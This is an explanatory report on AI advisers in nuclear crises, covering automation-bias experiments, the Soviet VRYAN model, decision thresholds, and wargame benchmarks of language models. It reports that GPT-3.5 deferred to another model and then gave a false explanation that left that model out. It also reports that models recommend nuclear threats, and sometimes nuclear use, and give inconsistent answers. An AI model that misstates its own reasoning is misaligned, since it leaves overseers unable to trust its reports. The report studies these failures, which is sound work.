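In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike. One group had received roughly correct advice in all four earlier crises, while the other had already received one plainly unreasonable warning in a low-risk crisis.

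| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Implied number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI adviser | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI adviser with a faultless record | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI adviser that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The summary gives percentages but not group sizes. The numbers in the right-hand column are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 113.

The groups were so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The faultless adviser raised launches by about 23 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 41 points. If two of the eleven people who launched had held back, the difference from the group without an adviser would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. But the direction of the result fits earlier research. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote,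 found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The eleven had seen the adviser do well four times, and it may have seemed better than they were at weighing 25 indicators in under two minutes. Their deference still looks like automation bias, because they could read the indicators for themselves and four successes are weak evidence. An adviser that guessed at random would call four yes-or-no outcomes correctly one time in 16.

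The choice of 67 percent probably also mattered. Tao Burga found that participants' own risk estimates predicted 89 percent of their decisions correctly, and that people tended to launch once their estimate passed about 61 percent. The adviser's figure was just above that threshold, so anyone who adopted it would be likely to launch, even without being persuaded of the merits of a first strike. An adviser that put the chance at 50 percent might have worried people just as much and produced far fewer launches. Because the adviser also recommended a strike outright, the experiment can't separate the effects of the number and the recommendation.

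The result for participants whose adviser had failed once is also ambiguous. They launched about as often as people with no adviser, which Burga interprets as a return to their own reasoning and a possible lesson for training. They may equally have stopped listening to the adviser. The experiment did not include a crisis in which the adviser was right and the indicators were misleading, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

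Burga ran the same test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models now several generations old, with ten runs per model in each condition. Without the adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the faultless adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation left out the adviser and described the indicators themselves as high-risk. If a staff used one model to check another, the second could therefore agree with the first and give a plausible but false explanation for agreeing. Burga recommends running such systems in parallel and never feeding one model's output to another.

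The thesis had no group with a human adviser, so it can't show that the participants trusted the advice because it came from a machine. They might have followed a confident intelligence officer just as readily. Burga acknowledges this and says that in that case he may not have measured automation bias.

### Civilians, cadets and unidentified aircraft

Two larger experiments did include human advisers, but the task was much less like nuclear command. Participants looked at an aircraft for ten or seven seconds and used its wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants didn't know that the recommendation was right or wrong at random.

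The first was Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study, in which participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI had a predicted 25 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

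That would be worrying for nuclear command, because most senior officials probably know a moderate amount about AI, but the downward part of the hump is based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. The study also measured how often people changed their minds, and they were right to do so about as often as they were wrong. It gives no overall rate for following wrong advice.

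Participants did not always favor the AI. When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as extensively tested, participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst, but when it was described as still in testing, they changed their answers more often for the AI. Perhaps people find an analyst who is still in training less useful than software that is still in development.

Kahn and colleagues did report error rates for the second experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by looking at the aircraft.

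| | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice rounds, without advice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds where it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as the researchers count it | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is a better guide than the second to how often people follow an AI's bad advice. The headline figures in the second row appear to include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could have made that mistake. The third row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups. In it, cadets followed bad advice about one time in twelve and civilians nearly one time in five. The rate must be higher still among people who began with the right answer, since only they could be misled.

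Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust in AI and suggest that military education may be the reason, though they accept they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The civilians chose between two possible answers and got 52 percent right during practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to the guess. By the definition above, many civilians who followed wrong advice may not have shown automation bias, because they had no good evidence of their own to ignore.

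The cadets still made fewer errors after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But a score from only five practice rounds is a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for it probably removes only part of the difference.

The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, while the cadets were future American officers who took it three years later. In the statistical model, knowing more about AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. This is evidence against the idea that AI education protected the cadets, though other parts of their training may have done so.

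The figures for rejecting correct advice are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, but the arithmetic doesn't seem to work. The researchers count 229 rejections in the 516 easier rounds where cadets had AI advice. The advice should have been right in about 258 of those rounds, and a cadet can only meaningfully reject correct advice after first giving a wrong answer. Even if the cadets had been guessing, that would have happened in only about 129 rounds.

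The most likely explanation is that the 44 and 45 percent figures include cadets who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree, and kept their answer. If so, the figures are very weak evidence about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The most useful result for nuclear advice may be the comparison between advisers. Cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1 percent of the time after advice from a human, a difference that could easily be chance. The description of the adviser mattered more. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. (The levels may be unreliable, since a table in the same paper puts the cadets' overall rate at 14 percent.)

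The cadets were somewhat willing to defer to an adviser with good credentials, whether human or machine, so their mistakes had little to do with automation itself. If the participants in Burga's thesis behaved the same way, keeping AI out of briefings would not solve the problem, because a confident officer with a faultless record could lead people into the same error. The credentials in these experiments were only a sentence on a screen. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing, and the cadets had no way to find that out.

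### Believing the machine when it agrees

Participants in the aircraft experiments had no stake in the answer, but a leader in a crisis usually has a view already, and perhaps a long-standing theory about the enemy. A simulation by the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European leaders that works on security policy, suggests that this could matter a great deal (reported in Pogrebna and Paul, 2026, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*).

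The participants included former military advisers, strategic analysts, behavioral scientists and technology developers. Working in groups, they went through the same fictional nuclear crisis three times. In the first round they had only intelligence updates and diplomatic options. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added AI-based bias warnings. Before each group deliberated, the warnings showed where bias might enter the decision, but they did not recommend any action.

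The participants noticed that they trusted the AI's output selectively. Groups treated it as confirmation when it matched their expectations, and one participant recalled, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". When it contradicted them, they tended to put it aside without investigating. Few groups could say when users would stop to ask what assumptions the output rested on or how they would detect an error.

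The same person can therefore show automation bias and algorithm aversion within an hour, depending on the machine's advice. An accurate adviser can also make a leader's judgment worse. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the enemy is preparing to attack, and that this is a fair estimate. The leader then consults an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not an attack is being prepared. If the AI's assessment is that the enemy is preparing to attack, the leader should become 86 percent sure. If its assessment is the opposite, the leader should drop to 27 percent. Over many such cases, these revised estimates would average 60 percent, matching the leader's original estimate.

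Now suppose the leader accepts the AI's assessment only when it agrees with their own, and so stays at 60 percent whenever the AI predicts no attack. The leader's average estimate rises to 74 percent, much higher than the evidence justifies, even though the AI doesn't tend to exaggerate and each update looks reasonable.

Some of this discounting is sensible. When a machine contradicts something a person has strong grounds to believe, a fault in the machine becomes a more likely explanation, and Petrov reasoned roughly this way. But it is a problem if people check only the unwelcome answers, and the participants thought people would be more skeptical when the system challenged their intuitions than when it affirmed them.

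The simulation is much weaker evidence than the experiments. Pogrebna and Paul collected participants' reflections, many of them about how real leaders might behave. They did not count how often participants accepted or rejected the AI's advice. The participants had also come to a workshop about bias, so they were looking for it.

Pogrebna and Paul give no measured result for the third round, which might have shown whether warnings reduce selective trust. Every group also did the rounds in the same order, so even if decisions had improved, it would have been hard to tell whether the warnings helped or the groups had learned from facing the same crisis twice before.

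### Would a president behave the same way?

None of the participants in these studies was a head of state. In the thesis, 68 percent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, 7 percent knew a significant amount about nuclear security, and 9 percent had a military affiliation. Three of the 34 people without an adviser launched a nuclear first strike even though the indicators looked calm, which suggests that some participants treated the exercise as a game.

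Tao Burga gives several reasons why real leaders might rely on AI less than his participants did. People often follow a machine to save effort, but leaders would presumably make the effort with millions of lives at stake. Leaders may also be more skeptical of AI than survey volunteers, and there is some evidence that they are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons.

He also gives reasons for expecting the opposite. A real crisis would be far more stressful, and stress generally makes people worse at thinking for themselves. His participants could read all 25 indicators, whereas a real system might analyze thousands, too many for any leader to check. The participants had also seen the adviser succeed only four times, but an officer who has seen no visible mistake for years may no longer be able to imagine the system failing.

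The last two reasons seem stronger than the argument about effort. A highly motivated leader may still be unable to examine thousands of indicators in ten minutes. Higher stakes would help most when the leader has the time and evidence to form an independent view.

The stakes could also make leaders more inclined to believe alarms. Participants in the European Leadership Network's simulation thought that decision makers would worry more about ignoring a real attack than about reacting to a false one. Such a leader would accept an alarm from the AI on less evidence than an all-clear. In Burga's experiment, the wrong advice was always alarming, so it can't show whether people would believe false reassurance from a machine as readily. The simulation's participants thought reassuring advice could also be dangerous, because a low predicted chance of war might tempt a leader to take bigger risks.

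A president would also be deciding with other people, while most participants in these experiments answered a survey alone. A group can catch a mistake if one member asks an awkward question. But Pogrebna and Paul's participants saw groups defer to whoever spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise. They also thought it was hard to reopen a question once a group had begun to agree. If the most confident person in the room has just read the AI's assessment, the group may add little to it.

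Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with mid-career and senior officers, and Burga suggests adding experts and human advisers to his. Either change would help, but neither design tests errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software didn't flag it. In the aircraft test, participants had to answer in every round before any advice appeared, so they had no chance to make this error. In Burga's experiment, someone had already told participants that there was a crisis. Warning crews ordinarily watch a quiet screen for months or years, with software that is supposed to alert them if anything changes.

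## How designers' assumptions shape the advice

Monitoring software needs a rule for when to raise the alarm, and somebody has to choose that rule. A system that recommends options requires many more such choices. Its designers decide what to measure, how much each measurement counts and which mistake would be worse. These choices can skew the advice even when every sensor works and nobody has tampered with anything. People call this bias, but they use the word for several different complaints.

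### What counts as bias

In statistics, bias is the difference between the average of a set of estimates and the true value. Suppose a base holds 20 missile launchers. On four satellite passes, one program counts 14, 26, 18 and 22, while another counts 25, 25, 26 and 24. The first program is unbiased because its counts average 20, even though they vary widely. The second is more consistent, but its counts average 25, so it has a bias of five launchers. Anyone who later learns the true number can measure that bias and correct for it.

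A recommendation can lean one way without any such error. Imagine two systems that both put the chance of an attack at 30 percent. One advises sending the bombers to remote airfields because its designers worried most about losing them on the ground. The other advises leaving them where they are because its designers worried most that moving them would frighten the enemy. Neither system has a fact wrong, so calling either one biased means disagreeing with how its designers weighed the two dangers.

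A system may also be faithfully repeating its government's doctrine. In the early 1980s, Soviet military writings consistently attributed an overwhelming advantage to whichever side launched massed nuclear strikes first, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). A model trained on those writings would probably have recommended striking early. A Soviet general could fairly have called that advice accurate, though almost anyone else would have considered it dangerously biased.

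Factual claims can be checked against events, which are a neutral standard, although nuclear attacks are too rare to provide much of a test. It's hard to find a neutral standard for recommendations. Comparing the advice with the average view of experts just brings in the experts' assumptions. Always advising restraint isn't neutral either, because it rests on the assumption that wrongly waiting does less harm than wrongly acting.

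Swapping the names of the two countries in a scenario is a useful but partial test for bias. If the advice changes and nobody can point to a relevant difference between the countries, the system is treating similar cases differently. But a system that recommends a first strike in both versions would pass.

Anyone who calls a recommendation biased has to say what standard they are judging it by. The standard could be the law, declared policy or the priorities of the person receiving the advice. For advice to a president, the president's own considered priorities seem the most natural standard, since the president has the authority to decide. But that standard offers no protection if those priorities are reckless.

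### The KGB's computer model

The best-documented case of assumptions built into nuclear advice is a Soviet computer program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most of what is public about it comes from a report by the Advisory Board, a panel that advises the US president on intelligence. The board's members and staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews for the report, which the US government declassified in 2015 with many passages still blacked out.

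The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979, according to the Board. The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. The program compared the combined military, economic and political power of the two superpowers, mainly to identify moments when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first.

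The database had 40,000 weighted elements, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The program fixed American power at 100 and rated Soviet power against it.

| Soviet rating (United States = 100) | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
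| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would warn that they could not guarantee the country's security |

These figures measured strength, but the model's purpose was to warn of an attack. The KGB's analysts connected the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model couldn't test this assumption, however good its data. There was some evidence against it, since the United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union.

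The scale made the problem worse. If American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, the rating would have fallen from 45 to 40. In principle, several years of strong American economic growth could have triggered a warning of nuclear attack even if no one in Washington was planning one.

Military and economic specialists reportedly built the model around the factors that Soviet officials considered decisive in the Second World War. That choice is understandable, given Germany's surprise invasion in 1941, but a nuclear war might be over before the size of the labor pool made any difference. The Board had not seen the model's individual elements, so outsiders cannot judge how sensible the weights were.

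A Politburo member who wanted to check the weights would have needed about 17 working weeks to read through 40,000 elements at one minute each. The Politburo reportedly received a monthly report instead.

### Looking for what Moscow expected

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. From then on, VRYAN was also the name of an intelligence program, and finding evidence of those preparations became the top priority for KGB officers abroad. A new KGB institute had to write their instructions by November. Some officers thought the rush had produced poorly thought-out requirements.

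According to the Board, Moscow wanted NATO's war plans and reports on the movement of expensive jewelry, rare paintings, and money and gold on Wall Street. In February 1983 it told offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. The order came with an assessment that the new American missiles bound for Europe would leave very little warning time.

The London officers who worked on this did not believe an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their own office was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called the result "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, recounts his version, in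 which officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and Moscow then became alarmed and asked for more.

The same collection includes a catalog of 292 warning signs, from activity in the White House parking lot to the treatment of documents in the US National Archives. Some mirrored how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war, for example by stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle in large numbers. With so many signs, at least one is almost certain to look unusual even in an ordinary month. If each had a 2 percent chance of doing so, about six would look unusual in an average month.

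According to an article in The Conversation, KGB analysts were trying to confirm a hypothesis, and agents sent them facts without context. Fairer instructions would have put equal emphasis on signs that Washington was not preparing for war, such as generals on vacation or half-empty ammunition depots. Better computers would not have helped, because the questions were already biased.

### How much did Soviet leaders rely on it?

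The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, and it gave them a single number for a confusing situation. Some evidence suggests that its results reached them. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, Fischer (1997) reports that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. He also cites a former KGB officer who wrote that reports from the collection program went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

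The most alarming claim is that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within weeks of falling below 40. The declassified report includes this claim but blacks out the words around it, so readers can't tell who made it or how reliable the source was. The Board was unsure how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo's thinking, and it found no sign that the model was tied to military plans.

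The main case for doubt comes from the historian Miles, who argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that in 1983 the project was still research and nobody would have trusted it enough to start a war. That October, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Officials were still arguing about which indicators to include and didn't settle the list of 292 until 1986. Many also distrusted the computers. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American systems had mistaken flocks of geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet systems deserved the same suspicion.

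Miles relies heavily on the archives of the Soviet Union's allies because the KGB's archives are closed. East Germany's intelligence service began collecting for the project in earnest only in 1985, and it may have known little about the computer model that the KGB had been running since 1979. The project and the model may even have been partly separate efforts. In his comments on the East German documents, Fischer finds no evidence that anyone gave the warning signs numerical weights, whereas the model the Board described consisted almost entirely of weighted signs.

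Andropov's private views also suggest that he did not simply follow a computer's output. In 1981 he told the head of East German state security that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". He expected them to seek enough superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way. Even so, the National Security Archive (2018) rejects the claim that 1983 was a "non crisis", citing Soviet statements about the fear of war, military reactions to NATO exercises and the intelligence program itself.

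Both could be true. Some Soviet leaders were probably frightened for other reasons, and VRYAN then reinforced their fear with a number and a steady supply of reports. The program is therefore a good example of how a system can present people's own assumptions back to them as findings, but it is much weaker evidence that a computer ever brought anyone closer to launching.

### When is 70 percent enough?

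VRYAN's designers chose 40 as its critical threshold. If they had chosen 50, the 1984 rating of 45 would have fallen below it and triggered the warning. Any system that turns an estimate into advice needs a threshold like this, and the right one depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed threat.

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, C1 the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C2 the cost of ignoring a real attack. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C1, because acting is a mistake only if the alarm is false. The expected cost of waiting is *p* × C2. Acting is the better choice when waiting has the higher expected cost, which happens when

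*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Here is what a system using this rule would recommend if it estimated a 70 percent chance of attack.

| Designers' view of the costs | Threshold for acting | Advice at 70 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two mistakes are equally bad | 50% | Act |
| Acting on a false alarm is nine times worse | 90% | Wait |
| Ignoring a real attack is nine times worse | 10% | Act |

The first two systems give opposite advice from the same estimate. Changing that estimate to 65 or 75 percent would not alter either recommendation. At 70 percent, the advice reverses when the designers treat a false alarm as about 2.3 times as bad as a missed attack. A president who hears only "the system recommends action" cannot tell whether the designers chose a value above or below that ratio.

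People have thresholds too, even if they never calculate them. If the participants in Tao Burga's experiment were weighing costs in this way, their threshold of about 61 percent means they treated a mistaken nuclear first strike as only about 1.6 times as bad as ignoring a real attack. Probably few of them would have agreed with that ratio if asked.

Designers can also easily get C2 wrong, because it should include only the harm that acting would prevent. Suppose a real attack would kill 50 million people at home, striking first would reduce this to 40 million, and a strike on a false alarm would bring retaliation that killed 50 million. A careless designer might enter 50 million for both the real attack and the false alarm, and get a threshold of 50 percent. But striking first saves only 10 million lives, so C2 should be 10 million and the threshold should be 83 percent. If the probability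 of a real attack is 70 percent, the careless system recommends a nuclear strike and the corrected one recommends waiting. The two systems differ because of a mistake rather than a difference in values, although this would be hard to tell from the recommendation.

Both versions ignore deaths in the enemy country. If the strike killed 30 million people there to save 10 million at home, a system that counted every life equally would never recommend it, even if the attack were certain. Designers would have to decide whether to count those 30 million people. A supporter of nuclear deterrence would object that the calculation also leaves out the attacks that the threat of retaliation prevents.

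The threshold should also depend on the action. The Board criticized American analysts who in 1984 had confidently dismissed Soviet fears of war as propaganda. It wanted such assessments to give each possible explanation two weights, one for how likely it was and another for the risk of wrongly rejecting it. Toning down a military exercise does little harm if the other side isn't afraid. If ignoring a genuine fear would do 19 times as much harm as toning down the exercise needlessly, then under the formula it is better to tone it down once the chance of genuine fear exceeds 5 percent. A low threshold can therefore favor caution, and a designer who used one threshold for every action would set it badly wrong for some of them.

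### The same choices inside a language model

A language model's advice reflects some view of which mistake is worse, even though nobody types C1 and C2 into it. That view can come from several sources.

What people have written about nuclear crises affects what a model trained on that text treats as a normal response. Much of the record is missing, because governments keep their best evidence secret and a crisis that fizzled out probably inspires fewer books than one that nearly ended in war. If the training text is mostly in English, it may also contain far more about what Americans think of Chinese intentions than about what Chinese officials think. These biases can arise without anyone deliberately corrupting the data.

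Developers then adjust the model using human preference ratings. In a common method, people choose the better of two answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores answers accordingly, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process can greatly amplify small preferences. Suppose a model starts out giving decisive and cautious answers equally often, and raters prefer the decisive one 60 percent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematics of the method, training raises those odds to a power that depends on how far developers let the ratings override the model's earlier behavior. With a power of 5, the odds become about 7.6 to 1, and the model gives the decisive answer 88 percent of the time. The raters may have been judging business advice, without considering nuclear weapons at all.

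Developers also train models to follow rules about what to refuse or encourage. A rule against recommending violence might make a model advise restraint in every crisis. Many people would welcome that restraint, but the same training could also bias the model's estimates. A model that had learned to sound reassuring might put the chance of an attack at 20 percent when the evidence supported 50 percent.

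The organization using the model adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each question and that users often don't see. An instruction to "give priority to the survival of our forces" would push the advice toward early action, while "assume that unusual movements are exercises unless there is evidence otherwise" would push it toward waiting. The system prompt is the easiest of these influences to inspect because it is a page of ordinary language, which a president's staff could read in a few minutes if they knew it existed.

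Finally, somebody decides how to choose the documents the model reads. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software often searches a large collection and passes on the closest matches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recent reports contain something alarming. An analyst asks for "signs of attack preparations", and eight of the ten reports that the search returns are alarming. The model then summarizes a sample that is 80 percent alarming, compared with 5 percent for the whole collection. The KGB's instructions to its officers had much the same effect, although the officers in London knew what they were leaving out.

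The specialists who built VRYAN could in principle have explained why they chose a particular weight. The developers of a language model did not choose the numbers inside it one by one, so they could not say what ratio of C1 to C2 it uses. An outsider could estimate the ratio by giving the model the same crisis many times with different probabilities of attack and noting the probability at which its recommendation changes. If it starts to recommend action at 80 percent, it is behaving as though a false alarm were four times as bad as a missed attack. If that threshold moves when someone rewords the question, the model has no stable ratio.

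A simpler precaution is to ask the model only for the probability and let the leader judge how bad each outcome would be. This would leave the most important value judgment to a person, but the training text and the selection of documents would still affect the probability.

### The Anthropic dispute

An argument over who sets these limits became public in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. He said the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune (2026).

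The Pentagon had threatened to cancel a $200 million contract with Anthropic and label the company a supply-chain risk, Tom's Hardware reported. According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in using AI for mass surveillance, and Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other because they treated Claude as both a security risk and essential to national security. President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and the company sued.

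Amodei defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought today's systems were not reliable enough. Better technology could remove that objection, and he allowed that such weapons might one day prove vital to national defense. He opposed mass surveillance as a threat to democratic values, and a more accurate model would make that threat worse.

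Neither exception clearly covers nuclear advice. A system that ranks options for a president but leaves the choice to them is not a fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's standard of lawful use would also offer little guidance, because it's hard to see what law would determine whether a threshold should be 50 or 90 percent.

The government's best argument is accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Amodei conceded part of this when he said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. An opinion piece in Small Wars Journal goes further, arguing that Anthropic can't claim any moral authority over military uses because it keeps selling technology that it expects to put many people out of work. Inconsistency on Anthropic's part would not make the Pentagon's uses any safer. Anthropic's best argument is that its engineers know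 the model's weaknesses, and that a company may decline to sell a product for a job the product can't do reliably.

The contract governed only how the Pentagon could use Claude. A Pentagon win would not have changed the training text, ratings and developer rules behind the model, and even under Anthropic's terms the Pentagon could still have written system prompts and selected documents for every permitted use. Changing suppliers might affect the advice more than either outcome, because models from different companies give measurably different advice in simulated crises. A command that had built its intelligence summaries around one company's model would get a new set of assumptions with the replacement.

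## What language models recommend in nuclear scenarios

Researchers have put language models into invented crises and recorded their choices. The models used nuclear weapons almost never in some experiments and almost every time in others. Some of that difference comes from the models, but much of it comes from how the researchers set up the crisis.

### The first wargames

Two experiments from 2024 shaped the later work. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames in which copies of a single model played eight invented nations. On each of 14 simulated days, the nations chose among 27 kinds of action, from opening peace talks to launching nuclear weapons.

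All five models tested escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. According to Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, it was also the only one of the five not trained on human ratings. This is weak evidence that such training makes models more restrained, because only one model lacked it.

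In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. The study is valuable because most of the nuclear experiments that followed have no human comparison.

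### Eight models as nuclear advisers

The largest test so far comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was an adviser on nuclear decision-making and asked it to recommend one action from a fixed list. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by filling in different countries and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

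Half of the scenarios are about escalation. In one, China has used conventional weapons to destroy half of the American nuclear arsenal. The adviser can recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. In the answer the researchers print, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat, reasoning that a first strike would be disproportionate and that the other options might not show how serious the attack was.

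The table shows the results for all the escalation scenarios.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
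| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Two of the five options were nuclear, so a model choosing at random would have picked one 40 percent of the time. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use in almost 30,000 answers, and no model recommended it in 2 percent or more of its answers.

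Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats this readily could help make such threats seem normal. That concern is reasonable, but it's hard to say whether 8 or 23 percent is too high because the researchers didn't give human experts the same scenarios. Many human strategists might also make a threat after losing half their arsenal. People sometimes choose nuclear use in simulations too, as a few participants without an adviser did in Tao Burga's experiment.

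No model was the most cautious in every scenario or question. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Claude was one of the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against joining arms control agreements in 54 percent of answers. Every model advised countries against starting to build nuclear weapons at least about 99 percent of the time. A government that tested a model only on that last question would conclude that the model was firmly against nuclear weapons, but would not learn how it behaves in a crisis.

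The fixed list of options also affects the results. Only one of the five options is restraint, and none allows the adviser to consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other topics. In arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation.

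Most of these alternatives resembled an option already on the list. The two scenario writers each judged which option every alternative was closest to, and in 28 of the 40 cases at least one of them picked the model's usual answer. Of the other 12 alternatives, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the usual answer and four were more forceful. The multiple-choice format therefore probably makes the models look slightly more forceful than they would be in free text, though 40 cases are too few to be sure.

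### Asking the same question again

A model's five answers all agreed for only 43 percent of escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. For 11 percent, its answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear option.

Some randomness in language models' answers is deliberate. The models choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which allows a fair amount of variation. They also shuffled the order of the options each time, which may have changed some answers.

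Inconsistent answers are a problem in an adviser because the person receiving the advice normally sees only one. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of recommending a nuclear threat in a certain crisis. Someone who asks once gets a definite recommendation with a fluent explanation and no sign that asking again might produce a different one. If two agencies each ask once, they will get conflicting advice 48 percent of the time. An officer who already favors a threat and asks up to three times has a 78 percent chance of getting a supporting recommendation to quote.

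Human advisers disagree with each other too, and a president may want them to. But if one general recommended a nuclear threat and five minutes later recommended no action, the president would ask what had changed. Asking a language model that question wouldn't help much, because it may have no record of its earlier answer and can produce a good argument for either recommendation.

Turning the temperature down would make a model's answers more repeatable but not better. If the model favors recommending a threat very slightly, a low temperature will tend to produce that recommendation every time, and nobody will see that it was a close call. Running the model many times and reporting how the answers split would be more informative. The split would show how strongly the model favored one answer, though not the probability that the advice is right.

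Five runs can also easily miss rare answers. A recommendation that a model gives 5 percent of the time has a 77 percent chance of not appearing in any of the five. So the share of prompts on which a model recommends a nuclear option sometimes, but not always, is probably higher than 24 percent.

Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models but recommended nuclear use the most, so consistency doesn't make a model safe. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78 percent of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts where it had also given a non-nuclear answer. Staff using DeepSeek could have reduced the danger by asking the same question several times. Doing so would have caught far fewer of Gemini's nuclear recommendations if they were as consistent as its other answers.

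### Which country is asking

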